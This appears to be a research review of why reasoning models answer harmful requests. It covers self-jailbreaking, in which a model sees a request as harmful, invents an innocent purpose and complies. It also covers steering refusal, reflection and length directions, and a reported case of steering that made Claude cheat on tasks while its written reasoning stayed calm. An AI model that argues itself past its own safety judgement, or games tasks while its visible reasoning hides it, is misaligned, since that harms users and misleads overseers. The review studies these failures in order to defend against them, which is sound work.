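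The most direct evidence comes from *Self-Jailbreaking*, in which Yong and Bach studied nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whose training had focused on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, the models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, a low bar that included vague guidance.

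In these traces, the model often writes that the request is harmful or illegal, assumes an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, and then answers. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* also describes reasoning models that first recognise harmful intent and then override that judgement in later steps. The excuses don't seem to be copied from the training data, since Yong and Bach did not find the usual phrases, such as ones about fiction or education, in the 1,000 examples used to train the s1.1 models.

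Between 20% and 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model, followed a trace with at least one of these excuses. The rest, at least 40% in every model, need another explanation.

Trace length is unlikely to explain the high compliance rates. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, half the length of the shortest trace in the refusal dilution experiment. A signal that fades over thousands of tokens can't account for rates this high after 500.

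The paper also argues that the models remain aware of the harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. But the instructions for detecting self-jailbreaking defined it as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful, which partly explains the high figure. In a separate test, three reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. All of those requests were harmful, so a model that classified every request as unsafe would have scored 100%.

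### Compliance and perceived harm along the trace

Yong and Bach made the internal measurements on s1.1-7B and the chat model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They extracted two directions from the chat model, using five pairs of opposing system prompts and 100 safety-related questions from XSTest, a benchmark of excessive refusal. The system prompts for the compliance direction told the model either to help or to refuse, and those for the perceived harmfulness direction told it to classify the question as either unsafe or safe. Each direction is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses.

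The compliance direction therefore fails the first test because it was built by contrasting answering with refusing. Its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction is only about 0.1, and Yong and Bach found that steering with the two directions had different effects on a classification task. This is evidence that compliance is separate from perceived harm, but to count as a task-completion drive, it would have to be separate from refusal.

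At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already scored much higher on compliance than the chat model, which had a strongly negative score. The reasoning trace hadn't started yet, so it can't have caused this difference. Training on harmless reasoning had evidently changed how the model responds to a harmful prompt, which is consistent with weaker safety training.

The harm reading at the same position is much less stable. Harmful requests scored as if they were safe when the direction was computed from response tokens, but as strongly harmful in both models when it was computed from prompt tokens. The absolute level of perceived harm therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of tokens, although both readings fell where excuses appeared in the trace that Yong and Bach plotted.

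To isolate the effect of an excuse, the researchers measured both scores in 102 hand-labelled cases, before and after the sentence containing it. They then regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer judged it to be self-jailbreaking, keeping all the earlier text the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
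| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is a good control because it rules out scores simply drifting as the trace grows. The content of the excuse is what affects the scores.

It is harder to tell whether the excuse changes the model's lasting judgement of the request, because the reading comes from the last token of a sentence about, say, education, and activations there may reflect the sentence more than the request. A reading at the end-of-thinking tokens would show whether the change lasts until the answer. Yong and Bach also don't report how often the model refused after continuing from the regenerated sentences, so the experiment links excuses to activations but not to answers.

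The rise in compliance could simply follow from the fall in perceived harm. If the model sees less harm, it has less reason to refuse, and a direction that contrasts answering with refusing will reflect the change. The breakdown by type of excuse hints that something else also raises compliance. Supposing a benign intent lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, but raised compliance by only 2.8, while treating the request as hypothetical lowered perceived harm by 3.5 and raised compliance by 4.4. This is weak evidence because the uncertainties on these figures are as large as 1.0.

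When Yong and Bach added the excuses to harmful requests, other models with ordinary safety training also complied more often. Those models had not been through the same reasoning training, so at least part of the effect comes from the text of the excuses.

### Steering after an excuse

Yong and Bach steered s1.1-7B along the perceived-harm and compliance directions just after an excuse in its reasoning. Without steering, about 90% of the answers accurately outlined what the user had asked for. Steering towards perceived harm made the model refuse more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. Steering away from compliance also increased refusals.

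The second result is little evidence for or against a separate drive, because pushing away from compliance is much the same as pushing towards refusal. The first is more informative because it shows that the model can still refuse after it has excused the request, and that perceived harm can cause the refusal. But like the result of any large push towards safety, it is consistent with both decay and override. The paper also describes no comparison with random directions or harmless requests.

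One version of the experiment comes closer to resetting the signal. Let $v$ be the harm direction at one layer and $V$ the directions for all layers joined into a single vector. The harm score is $p = \langle h, v\rangle / \lVert V \rVert$. Instead of a fixed push, Yong and Bach added $-0.1\,p\,v$, which they describe as resembling a direct reversal of the excuse's effect. Ignoring the edits in earlier layers, the new score is

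$$p' = p\left(1 - 0.1\,\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert V \rVert}\right).$$

This reaches zero only if $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 10\,\lVert V \rVert$, and the model's score before the excuse may not have been zero. The edit moves the signal back in the right direction, but the paper doesn't relate the size of that change to the original drop. The published result is also a single example, in which the model refused.

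In that example, the steered model wrote a more cautious trace before it refused, so steering may have worked largely by changing the trace. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), steering reasoning models towards safety similarly reduced unsafe content in both the traces and the answers. Separating the trace's effect on the answer from steering's direct effect would again require keeping the trace fixed.

### Fifty safety examples

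Yong and Bach removed most of this compliance by retraining the chat model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety. Compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak. The model's scores on the two reasoning benchmarks they used did not drop.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score at the end of the prompt was also lower than before retraining.

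A toy calculation with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Suppose a language model refuses when perceived harm $h$ exceeds its general readiness to comply $k$, that training sets $k$, and that an excuse lowers $h$ by 3.

| Model and trace | $h$ | $k$ | $h - k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5 | 1 | 4, refuses |
| After reasoning training, no excuse | 5 | 4 | 1, refuses |
| After reasoning training, with an excuse | 2 | 4 | −2, answers |
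| With safety examples added, with an excuse | 2 | 1 | 1, refuses |

Here $k$ stays constant during a trace, so the pattern doesn't require a drive that grows as the model works. Weaker safety training and a lowered judgement of harm are together enough to produce it. This account also allows for harmful answers without an excuse, since some requests will start with a lower $h$. A growing drive could produce the same behaviour, but nothing measured so far requires one.

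### Heads that attend to an empty span

Yong and Bach use their account to explain why an empty trace makes reasoning models safer, since a model that doesn't think can't excuse the request. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) proposes instead that certain attention heads use the empty thinking span to support refusal.

Yan and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers on two benchmarks.

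| Model | HEx-PHI, thinking on / off | HarmBench, thinking on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% / 15.4% | 22.6% / 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% / 9.8% | 19.0% / 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% / 7.6% | 30.2% / 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% / 7.4% | 15.3% / 10.5% |

The researchers looked for the cause in Qwen3-4B. With thinking off, the template contains an empty pair of thinking tags, and a probe at the blank token between them could separate requests the model would refuse from those it would comply with. With thinking on, the two groups overlapped when the researchers averaged over the trace. Harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separable in both modes, so the model seemed to detect harm either way.

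This comparison favours the empty span, which comes just before the answer and so must contain most of the information that determines it. When thinking is on, the matching position is the end-of-thinking tokens, not the average of the trace.

Yan and colleagues identified the heads by where each one attended as the model produced its first token after a harmful prompt. Some attended mainly to the template's "assistant" token with thinking on and switched to the empty span with thinking off. Part of that switch is unavoidable, because the empty span exists only with thinking off. The first token also begins the trace in one mode and the answer in the other. According to the abstract, these heads support refusal by reducing their attention to the trace, but at the first token there is no trace yet.

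With thinking off, the researchers then removed the selected heads' outputs and, for comparison, those of the same number of random heads in each layer. Removing the selected heads lowered the refusal score more. This score is the share of test prompts whose activations lie on the refusal side of a probe's threshold, though the researchers call it a refusal rate. They don't give exact values for the drop or report how many answers changed. The score also fell at the blank token, although they had chosen the heads for what they do at the first generated token. So the heads probably help to build the refusal signal, but it isn't clear that they do so by reading the empty span.

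If these heads do matter, thinking removes some of the support for refusal, and no competing signal has to grow. This loss would occur as soon as the trace begins, rather than gradually as the trace gets longer.

### What training on mathematics changes

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The share of harmful answers rose by 5.27 percentage points on average. As a control, they replaced the question in each problem with one that the model could answer by copying a phrase, and left the rest of the text unchanged. After fine-tuning on this version, the share of harmful answers fell by 0.05 points on average.

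Results varied widely around the averages. The rate of harmful answers from Mixtral-8x7B rose by 13.3 points even with the copying task. But in all eight models, the rate ended up 3.3 to 10.9 points higher with the mathematics version than with the copying version, so the content of the training seems to matter. The copied answers were also much shorter, so length is another possible cause.

In a further comparison, the researchers used another model to edit longer solutions so that they either contained or avoided mental shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess. Training on solutions with shortcuts increased harmful answers in all eight models. Training on those without shortcuts reduced harmful answers in five, though Mixtral's still rose by 29.2 points. Training on long harmless reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe, and careless reasoning seems to do more damage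 than careful reasoning of similar length.

Training on mathematics may affect safety because the two rely on some of the same neurons. Yan and colleagues identified neurons that were more active when the bad intent in a harmful request was explicit. Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful answers by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered them by 2.19. Zeroing the identified neurons also cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. Training that adjusts these neurons for mathematics could therefore weaken refusal.

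The probe readings from Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. After GSM8K training, the average probe score at the blank token fell by 44% in the later layers, from 0.336 to 0.188, while the heads' shift in attention hardly changed. Weaker safety training can explain that drop, but a drive that builds up during a trace can't, because thinking was off and the model had written no excuse or plan.

### Agents at work

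A task-completion drive might be easier to find in agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes failures under pressure to complete a task and recommends separating cases where a model misses a constraint from those where it recognises the constraint but doesn't follow it. Only the second kind would suggest override. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that handle images and text refused less when they used tools. The paper proposes that the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, which resembles decay, and that the model concentrates on reporting what it found, which resembles override. Repeating the request and image before the final response partly restored refusal, but this could help whether the cause is decay or override.

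If models have a general drive to comply, reasoning should increase compliance with harmful and beneficial requests alike. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports this pattern. Asking models to reason briefly first raised harmful compliance from 13.1% to 34.1% in GPT-4o and from 10.4% to 31.3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Average beneficial compliance also rose, from 36.8% to 51.0%. However, a loss of caution that affected both kinds of request would produce the same behavioural results.

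*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to steering a competing signal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent. Most of the internal change came from the tool descriptions, particularly their structured format. The chatbot's refusal direction separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.927, which fell to 0.740 when the prompt included those descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text brought it back to 0.885. A chatbot prompt padded to the same length scored 0.916, so length explained little of the drop.

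The researchers computed a "Schema Direction" as the average difference between activations with the structured format and with plain text. Subtracting it while the model wrote its response raised refusal from 5.0% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. At double the strength, refusal was only 20.0% because 77.5% of the outputs were malformed.

This passes part of the third test, since removing the signal restored many refusals, but it doesn't pass the first. For harmful requests, the Schema Direction pointed against the refusal direction at every layer, so subtracting it also pushes towards refusal. Pan and colleagues didn't remove the component the two directions share and steer with the rest. For benign requests, the Schema Direction stopped opposing refusal in the later layers, which would be odd if it were a general push to act. The signal also comes from the prompt,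 and they didn't test whether it rises as the agent works.

Another candidate is the "desperate" direction from Anthropic's experiments on emotion-like directions in Claude. The Decoder reports that steering towards it made the model more likely to cheat on tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm, and that steering towards "calm" made cheating less likely. Such a direction could push a model to finish a task by any means without leaving evidence in the trace. The experiments measured cheating and did not test whether the direction also overcomes refusal. A direct test would track activation along such a direction through a reasoning agent's traces, remove the direction's overlap with refusal, and return the activation to its early value just before the agent acts on a harmful request.

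## Steering reflection, backtracking and reasoning length

If a drive to finish the task leads reasoning models to comply despite their own objections, making them reconsider more often should restore some refusals. Researchers can already steer how often a model reconsiders and how long it reasons, using the same kind of edit they apply to refusal. They have mostly done this to make models cheaper to run or better at mathematics, so their results provide little direct evidence about safety. But testing refusal this way requires knowing which of these edits work and what else they change.

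*Backtracking* means abandoning one approach and trying another. *Reflection* also covers checking a step and keeping it. In a trace, both often begin with a word such as "Wait".

### Directions for reasoning behaviours

Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing two kinds of request, but to find a backtracking direction they must compare passages within traces, which first need to be labelled. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) generated traces for 500 reasoning tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They then used GPT-4o to label passages with categories such as deduction, uncertainty and backtracking.

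For each behaviour $c$, they averaged the residual stream over the labelled passages and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_c = \bar a_c - \bar a_{\text{all}}.$$

The overall average includes the labelled passages too, but this barely matters. If they make up a share $p$ of the text and the rest averages $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$, then $\bar a_{\text{all}} = p\,\bar a_c + (1-p)\,\bar a_{\text{rest}}$, and so

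$$u_c = (1-p)\,(\bar a_c - \bar a_{\text{rest}}).$$

This vector has the same direction as the ordinary difference of means but is shorter, which doesn't matter because the researchers rescaled every vector. They also included the token just before each passage to capture the point where the model switches to the new behaviour.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token predictions. Testing every vector at every layer and passage would take many runs, so they used *attribution patching*, a linear approximation:

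$$\Delta L \approx u_c^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

where $L$ measures the change in the predictions and $a$ is the activation. They took the layer with the largest effect but skipped early layers where the vectors resembled particular tokens.

They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks in three distilled R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. The paper shows the size of these effects only in a chart. The two vectors had a moderately positive cosine similarity, so steering one behaviour may partly steer the other.

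Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. They also capped each response at 1,000 tokens, so their results don't show whether steering still works in much longer traces. They didn't measure whether the steered models solved more tasks.

### A backtracking vector from a model that doesn't backtrack

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model used in many of the refusal experiments, started out as Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained only to predict text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction already existed before the reasoning training. They generated traces for 300 prompts with the distilled model, ran both models on these traces, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations.

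The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the distilled model backtrack, with similar strength, but neither made the base model do so. Reasoning training therefore seems to have taught the model to respond in a new way to something it already represented.

The most effective vectors came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. So part of what leads to a "Wait" is present well before the word appears. The vector from the base model didn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait" and "but", so a direct boost to those words can't explain its effect.

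Ward and colleagues compared it with several other edits, including vectors for deduction and for restating the problem, and it had the largest effect. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, while the text stayed coherent. This matters for refusal experiments because any disturbance might make a model reconsider, which might change its answer. The self-doubt and loops that followed positive mismatch steering in GPT-OSS-120B could partly be a reaction to the disturbance itself.

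The vector was also a poor probe for backtracking. Activations projected positively onto it through much of the trace, whether or not backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the projection was low. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions together trigger backtracking.

Here a direction controls a behaviour that it doesn't track, unlike the many probes that predict a behaviour without controlling it. This casts some doubt on how Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured the refusal signal, because a direction that controls refusal might not track it.

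Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which is an imperfect measure. GPT-4o labelled 63% of these matches as backtracking without steering, but only 48% under the strongest steering. When the researchers read matches themselves, they judged about 83% to be backtracking. Still, strong steering probably adds some occurrences of "Wait" that don't lead to any change of approach.

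### Three levels of reflection

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, which are not reasoning models. Each prompt contained a grade-school mathematics problem and a worked solution with a deliberate reasoning error, so that the model had something to correct. The prompt ended with one added word or symbol, intended to encourage the model to reconsider, leave the choice open or get the result at once.

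| Level of reflection | Added at the end | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 40% | 60% |
| Intrinsic | "#", "%" or an end-of-sequence token | 30% | 34% |
| None | "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5% | 15% |

(The paper prints Gemma's triggered average as 58.6%, but the scores for the three words average 60.3%.)

Each steering vector is the difference between the average activations at the added token for two of these levels. Chang and colleagues added a vector at that token only, in one layer. Steering towards reflection generally raised accuracy, but by less than writing a word such as "Wait" did. Steering away from reflection lowered accuracy by more, and they conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

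Some of that asymmetry could come from the starting points. With the end-of-sequence token, Qwen solved 33% of the problems, only 7 points below its average for triggered reflection. With "Wait" it solved 36%, so it could lose 31 points before reaching its no-reflection level. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reflection, because an edit that damages the model lowers accuracy too. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from damage.

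Chang and colleagues also used the vectors to find new trigger words, by ranking ordinary words by how closely their effect on the activations matched the reflection direction. The list for Gemma included "Oops", which gave 70% accuracy, higher than any of the three standard words.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

Reasoning length also corresponds to a direction in activation space. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected traces from distilled R1 models on 1,000 grade-school problems. It averaged the activations over all the tokens of each trace, then subtracted the mean for traces under 100 tokens from the mean for traces over 1,000. Adding this vector made the models' reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter.

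Longer reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 easy problems by about 10% and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about as much. It had no clear benefit on harder problems. Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every model on both sets of problems.

The researchers then made a permanent edit. They found the 2% of attention heads that push hardest towards short reasoning, and removed that component from the weights through which each head writes to the residual stream:

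$$W \leftarrow W\,(I - \hat v \hat v^\top),$$

where $\hat v$ is the length direction scaled to length one. This is directional ablation applied to a few heads' output weights instead of the activations. In the distilled Llama model, accuracy on the full grade-school test rose from 82.3% to 89.0%.

That gain came with little change in average length. The Llama model's traces grew by 3.6% across the benchmarks. The shortest 5% of its traces on the grade-school test grew from 73 to 93 tokens, and accuracy on them rose from 88.9% to 97.1%. Twenty extra tokens can hold a missing step of arithmetic, so length may still be part of the explanation. But the direction was built by comparing traces over 1,000 tokens with traces under 100, and the longer traces are also likely to contain more checking, more uncertainty and more complete calculations. The direction probably carries some of these differences,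 which the name "length direction" leaves out.

### Blocking the word "Wait"

A cruder way to reduce reflection is to forbid the words that introduce it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 for "Wait", 1.5 for a second token and 0.5 for a third. Blocking "Wait" means replacing its score $z$ with a very large negative number, so that $e^{z}$ is practically zero.

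| Token | Score | Probability | Probability with "Wait" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 2.0 | 55% | 0% |
| Second token | 1.5 | 33% | 73% |
| Third token | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

The probability that "Wait" had is divided between the two remaining tokens, whose probabilities stay in the same ratio, about 2.7 to 1. If the second token is "But", the model may well reflect anyway.

Wang, Feng and colleagues therefore blocked a longer list of words, along with their variants in spelling and capitalization, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). They built the list from words that appeared often in 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. It includes "hmm" and "alternatively", but also ordinary words such as "but", "however" and "maybe".

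On three sets of competition problems, this made the traces of three text models 13% to 31% shorter and changed their accuracy by −2.2 to +6 percentage points. QwQ-32B went from 66.7% to 68.0% on one set of 30 problems, which is two more correct answers over five runs, so the safest conclusion is that accuracy hardly changed. A smaller model that works with images did worse on its hardest benchmark, where its traces became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

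Blocking doesn't remove all reflection. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation without using any of the forbidden words. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes blocking "Wait" only where its probability is low. A model tends to give the opening word of a reflection a lower probability when it is only confirming what it has already worked out than when it reflects for other reasons. This selective blocking shortened the output and preserved performance, and other words could still introduce the reflections that mattered.

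Blocking is useful for experiments because, unlike activation steering, it changes only the token the model writes and leaves the activations at the blocked position unchanged. Any later effects must therefore come through the text. Steering with a reflection vector, like steering with a refusal vector, changes both the activations and the text.

### Steering at the start of each step

*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *When Thinking Backfires*, limited where it steered activations. It split traces into steps at blank lines and marked a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". The steering direction is the difference between reflection steps and other steps in each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the first token of a step.

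They then steered only at those first tokens, perhaps 10 to 20 positions in a 2,000-token trace. Steering at every token reduced accuracy at much lower strengths. The table shows the results under the strongest suppression of reflection.

| Model | Accuracy, grade-school problems | Change in tokens | Accuracy, harder problems | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1% → 88.3% | −48.5% | 86.0% → 82.1% | −31.6% |
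| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% → 95.1% | −43.2% | 91.4% → 89.2% | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5% → 96.4% | −32.4% | 93.1% → 92.7% | −20.9% |

Yan, Sun and colleagues conclude that much reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models. The distilled Llama model, a partial exception, lost 7.7 points on high-school computer science and 6.4 on professional accounting, while the two larger models lost less than a point on either. Results about reflection in this model may therefore not apply to larger ones, which is a problem because much of the evidence on refusal comes from the Llama model.

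*ThinkEdit* found that shortening the reasoning always reduced accuracy, while *ReflCtrl* found that it often had almost no effect on it. Which tokens are removed may matter more than how many. But the methods also differ, since *ThinkEdit* steered throughout the trace, and *ReflCtrl* found that steering at every token does more harm.

Yan, Sun and colleagues also propose that the model's uncertainty triggers reflection. In the Llama model, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of this uncertainty, averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in steps before anything else. As further evidence, they used projections onto the reflection direction to predict whether an answer was correct. In the Qwen model this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a classifier that used the last layer's activation. But the projections came from every layer and the classifier's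 input from only one, so projections onto random directions in every layer would have been a fairer comparison. For QwQ-32B, both AUROCs were below 0.57, barely better than chance.

If uncertainty does cause reflection, it isn't clear which kind of uncertainty does. A model can be certain about how to carry out a request but uncertain about whether it should. All of this evidence comes from mathematics.

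### What is known about safety

These steering and blocking experiments measured how often models reflected, how long they reasoned or how many problems they solved. They did not measure refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones or resistance to attack, and good results in mathematics can't replace those measurements. In *Steering Externalities*, steering chat models to produce JSON, a common data format, also lowered their refusal rates, even though producing JSON is unrelated to safety.

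The closest safety evidence comes from prompting a model to reflect, not from steering it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a defence in which the model reflects on its own output at added checkpoints. As the number of reflection rounds rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the success rate of eight kinds of attack fell almost steadily in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In most settings, performance on ordinary tasks fell little or not at all. *Self-Guard* (2026) also aims to defend reasoning models by strengthening their self-reflection.

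This is evidence that reflection aimed at safety can help, but not that a general habit of writing "Wait" would, because a model can recheck its arithmetic without considering whether the request is harmful. Each extra checkpoint also gives the model another chance to catch harmful output, which a reflection vector would not necessarily provide.

Many attacks press a model to answer at once, and Chang and colleagues suggest that these attacks succeed by suppressing reflection. Their experiments had models correct planted errors in mathematics and didn't test this idea on harmful requests.

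Reflection could even make a model less safe, since the excuses that Yong and Bach found in *Self-Jailbreaking* are a kind of reconsideration. Wang and colleagues blocked words including "but", "however" and "maybe", which could introduce an excuse as easily as an objection. Blocking them when a request is harmful might remove either. The effect could also be small, since most visible changes of direction in a trace don't change the outcome.

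A safety test also has to include harmless requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri and colleagues warn that current defences may mainly push models towards refusal without improving their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A reflection vector that made a model doubt every request would have the same fault.

The reflection direction might also overlap with the refusal direction, in which case steering with it would change refusal directly. The distilled Llama model is well suited to checking this, because researchers have already extracted refusal, backtracking and reflection directions from it. The same measurement would help test whether Yamaguchi and colleagues' trace direction partly represents a tendency to stop and check, which could explain why ablating it also hurt performance on mathematics.

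### Shorter traces as a confound

Suppressing reflection during harmful requests also shortens the reasoning traces. If the compliance rate changes, the cause could be either the loss of reflection or the shorter trace. Both are plausible, and length could matter because the refusal signal may weaken over long harmless reasoning.

The figures published in *ReflCtrl* show that suppression removes much more than the reflective passages. On grade-school problems, the distilled Llama model wrote 1,596 tokens on average, and 23.2% of its reasoning tokens were reflection, which leaves about 370 reflective tokens and 1,226 others. Under the strongest suppression, the average fell to 821. Even if every reflective token was removed, at least 405 of the others must have been removed too, a third of the non-reflective text.

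Yan, Sun and colleagues report that reflection tokens fell two to three times as much as other tokens, which fits this arithmetic. This suits their purpose because the steering mainly reduces reflection. In a safety experiment, however, the edited trace differs from the original in its length and other reasoning as well as its reflection. On a harmful request, that other reasoning could include the plan for carrying it out.

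Adding the reflection vector creates the same difficulty, because it more than doubled the length of the Llama model's traces on these problems, from 1,596 tokens to 3,577. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with forced longer reasoning also have this difficulty, because they sometimes inserted "Wait".

### Traces of equal length

To separate the two, an experimenter needs traces that are equally long but differ in how much reflection they contain. One way to make them is to edit the text directly:

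1. Take an unsteered trace for a harmful request that contains several reflective passages.
2. Replace each of these passages with one that has the same number of tokens but doesn't reconsider anything.
3. Give both versions to the unsteered model as plain text, and compare how often it refuses.
4. Repeat this at several lengths, and with harmless requests.

Reflection on a harmful request often mentions law or ethics. If the replacement text leaves these out, the comparison tests the effect of mentioning harm as well as the effect of reconsidering. A fair replacement includes the same facts as plain statements, without reconsidering the request.

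Steering could also produce such traces if the experimenter suppressed reflection and kept the model from closing its trace before a set length. But a model forced to continue may produce rambling or repetitive text. Choosing pairs of natural traces of equal length avoids this problem but risks selecting unusual ones. Editing the text has the advantage that the experimenter knows exactly what has changed.

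The simplified margin $s - c$ shows what the hypotheses predict. The model refuses as long as the safety signal $s$ exceeds the competing signal $c$. Let $L$ be the length of the trace in thousands of tokens, and let $P$ be the part of $L$ that the model spends planning its answer. Reflective traces are half reflection and half planning by token count, and all other traces are entirely planning.

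Under decay, the safety signal $s$ falls with length $L$, so $s = 6 - L$, while the competing signal stays at $c = 3$. Under override, the safety signal stays at $s = 6$ and the competing signal grows with planning $P$, so $c = 3 + P$. In a third possibility, the safety signal decays but reflection restores part of it, which adds 2 to $s$ in the reflective trace.

| Trace | Decay | Override | Decay, partly restored by reflection |
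|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, no reflection | 2, refuses | 2, refuses | 2, refuses |
| 2,000 tokens, no reflection | 1, refuses | 1, refuses | 1, refuses |
| 4,000 tokens, no reflection | −1, answers | −1, answers | −1, answers |
| 4,000 tokens, half reflection | −1, answers | 1, refuses | 1, refuses |

An ordinary blocking experiment compares the 4,000-token reflective trace with the 2,000 tokens that remain after its reflection is removed. Under override, the margin is 1 in both cases, so the experimenter would conclude that reflection doesn't matter, even though at equal length it determines whether the model refuses or answers. Under simple decay, removing the reflection turns an answer into a refusal, and the experimenter might conclude that reflection is harmful when the only cause is the change in length.

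The equal-length control compares the two 4,000-token traces. If reflection makes no difference there but longer traces increase compliance, the results fit simple decay but not this version of override. They would also fit a version in which the competing signal grows with every token, reflective or not. If reflection does make a difference, simple decay is wrong, but override and restored decay predict the same refusals in all four traces.

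Measuring the safety signal just before the answer can distinguish override from restored decay. Under override, the signal is 6 in both long traces, while under restored decay it is 4 with reflection and 2 without. The measurement should use a direction extracted from late positions. The experimenter should first check that projections onto this direction track natural differences in refusal, because steering with the backtracking vector changed a behaviour that projections onto that vector did not track.
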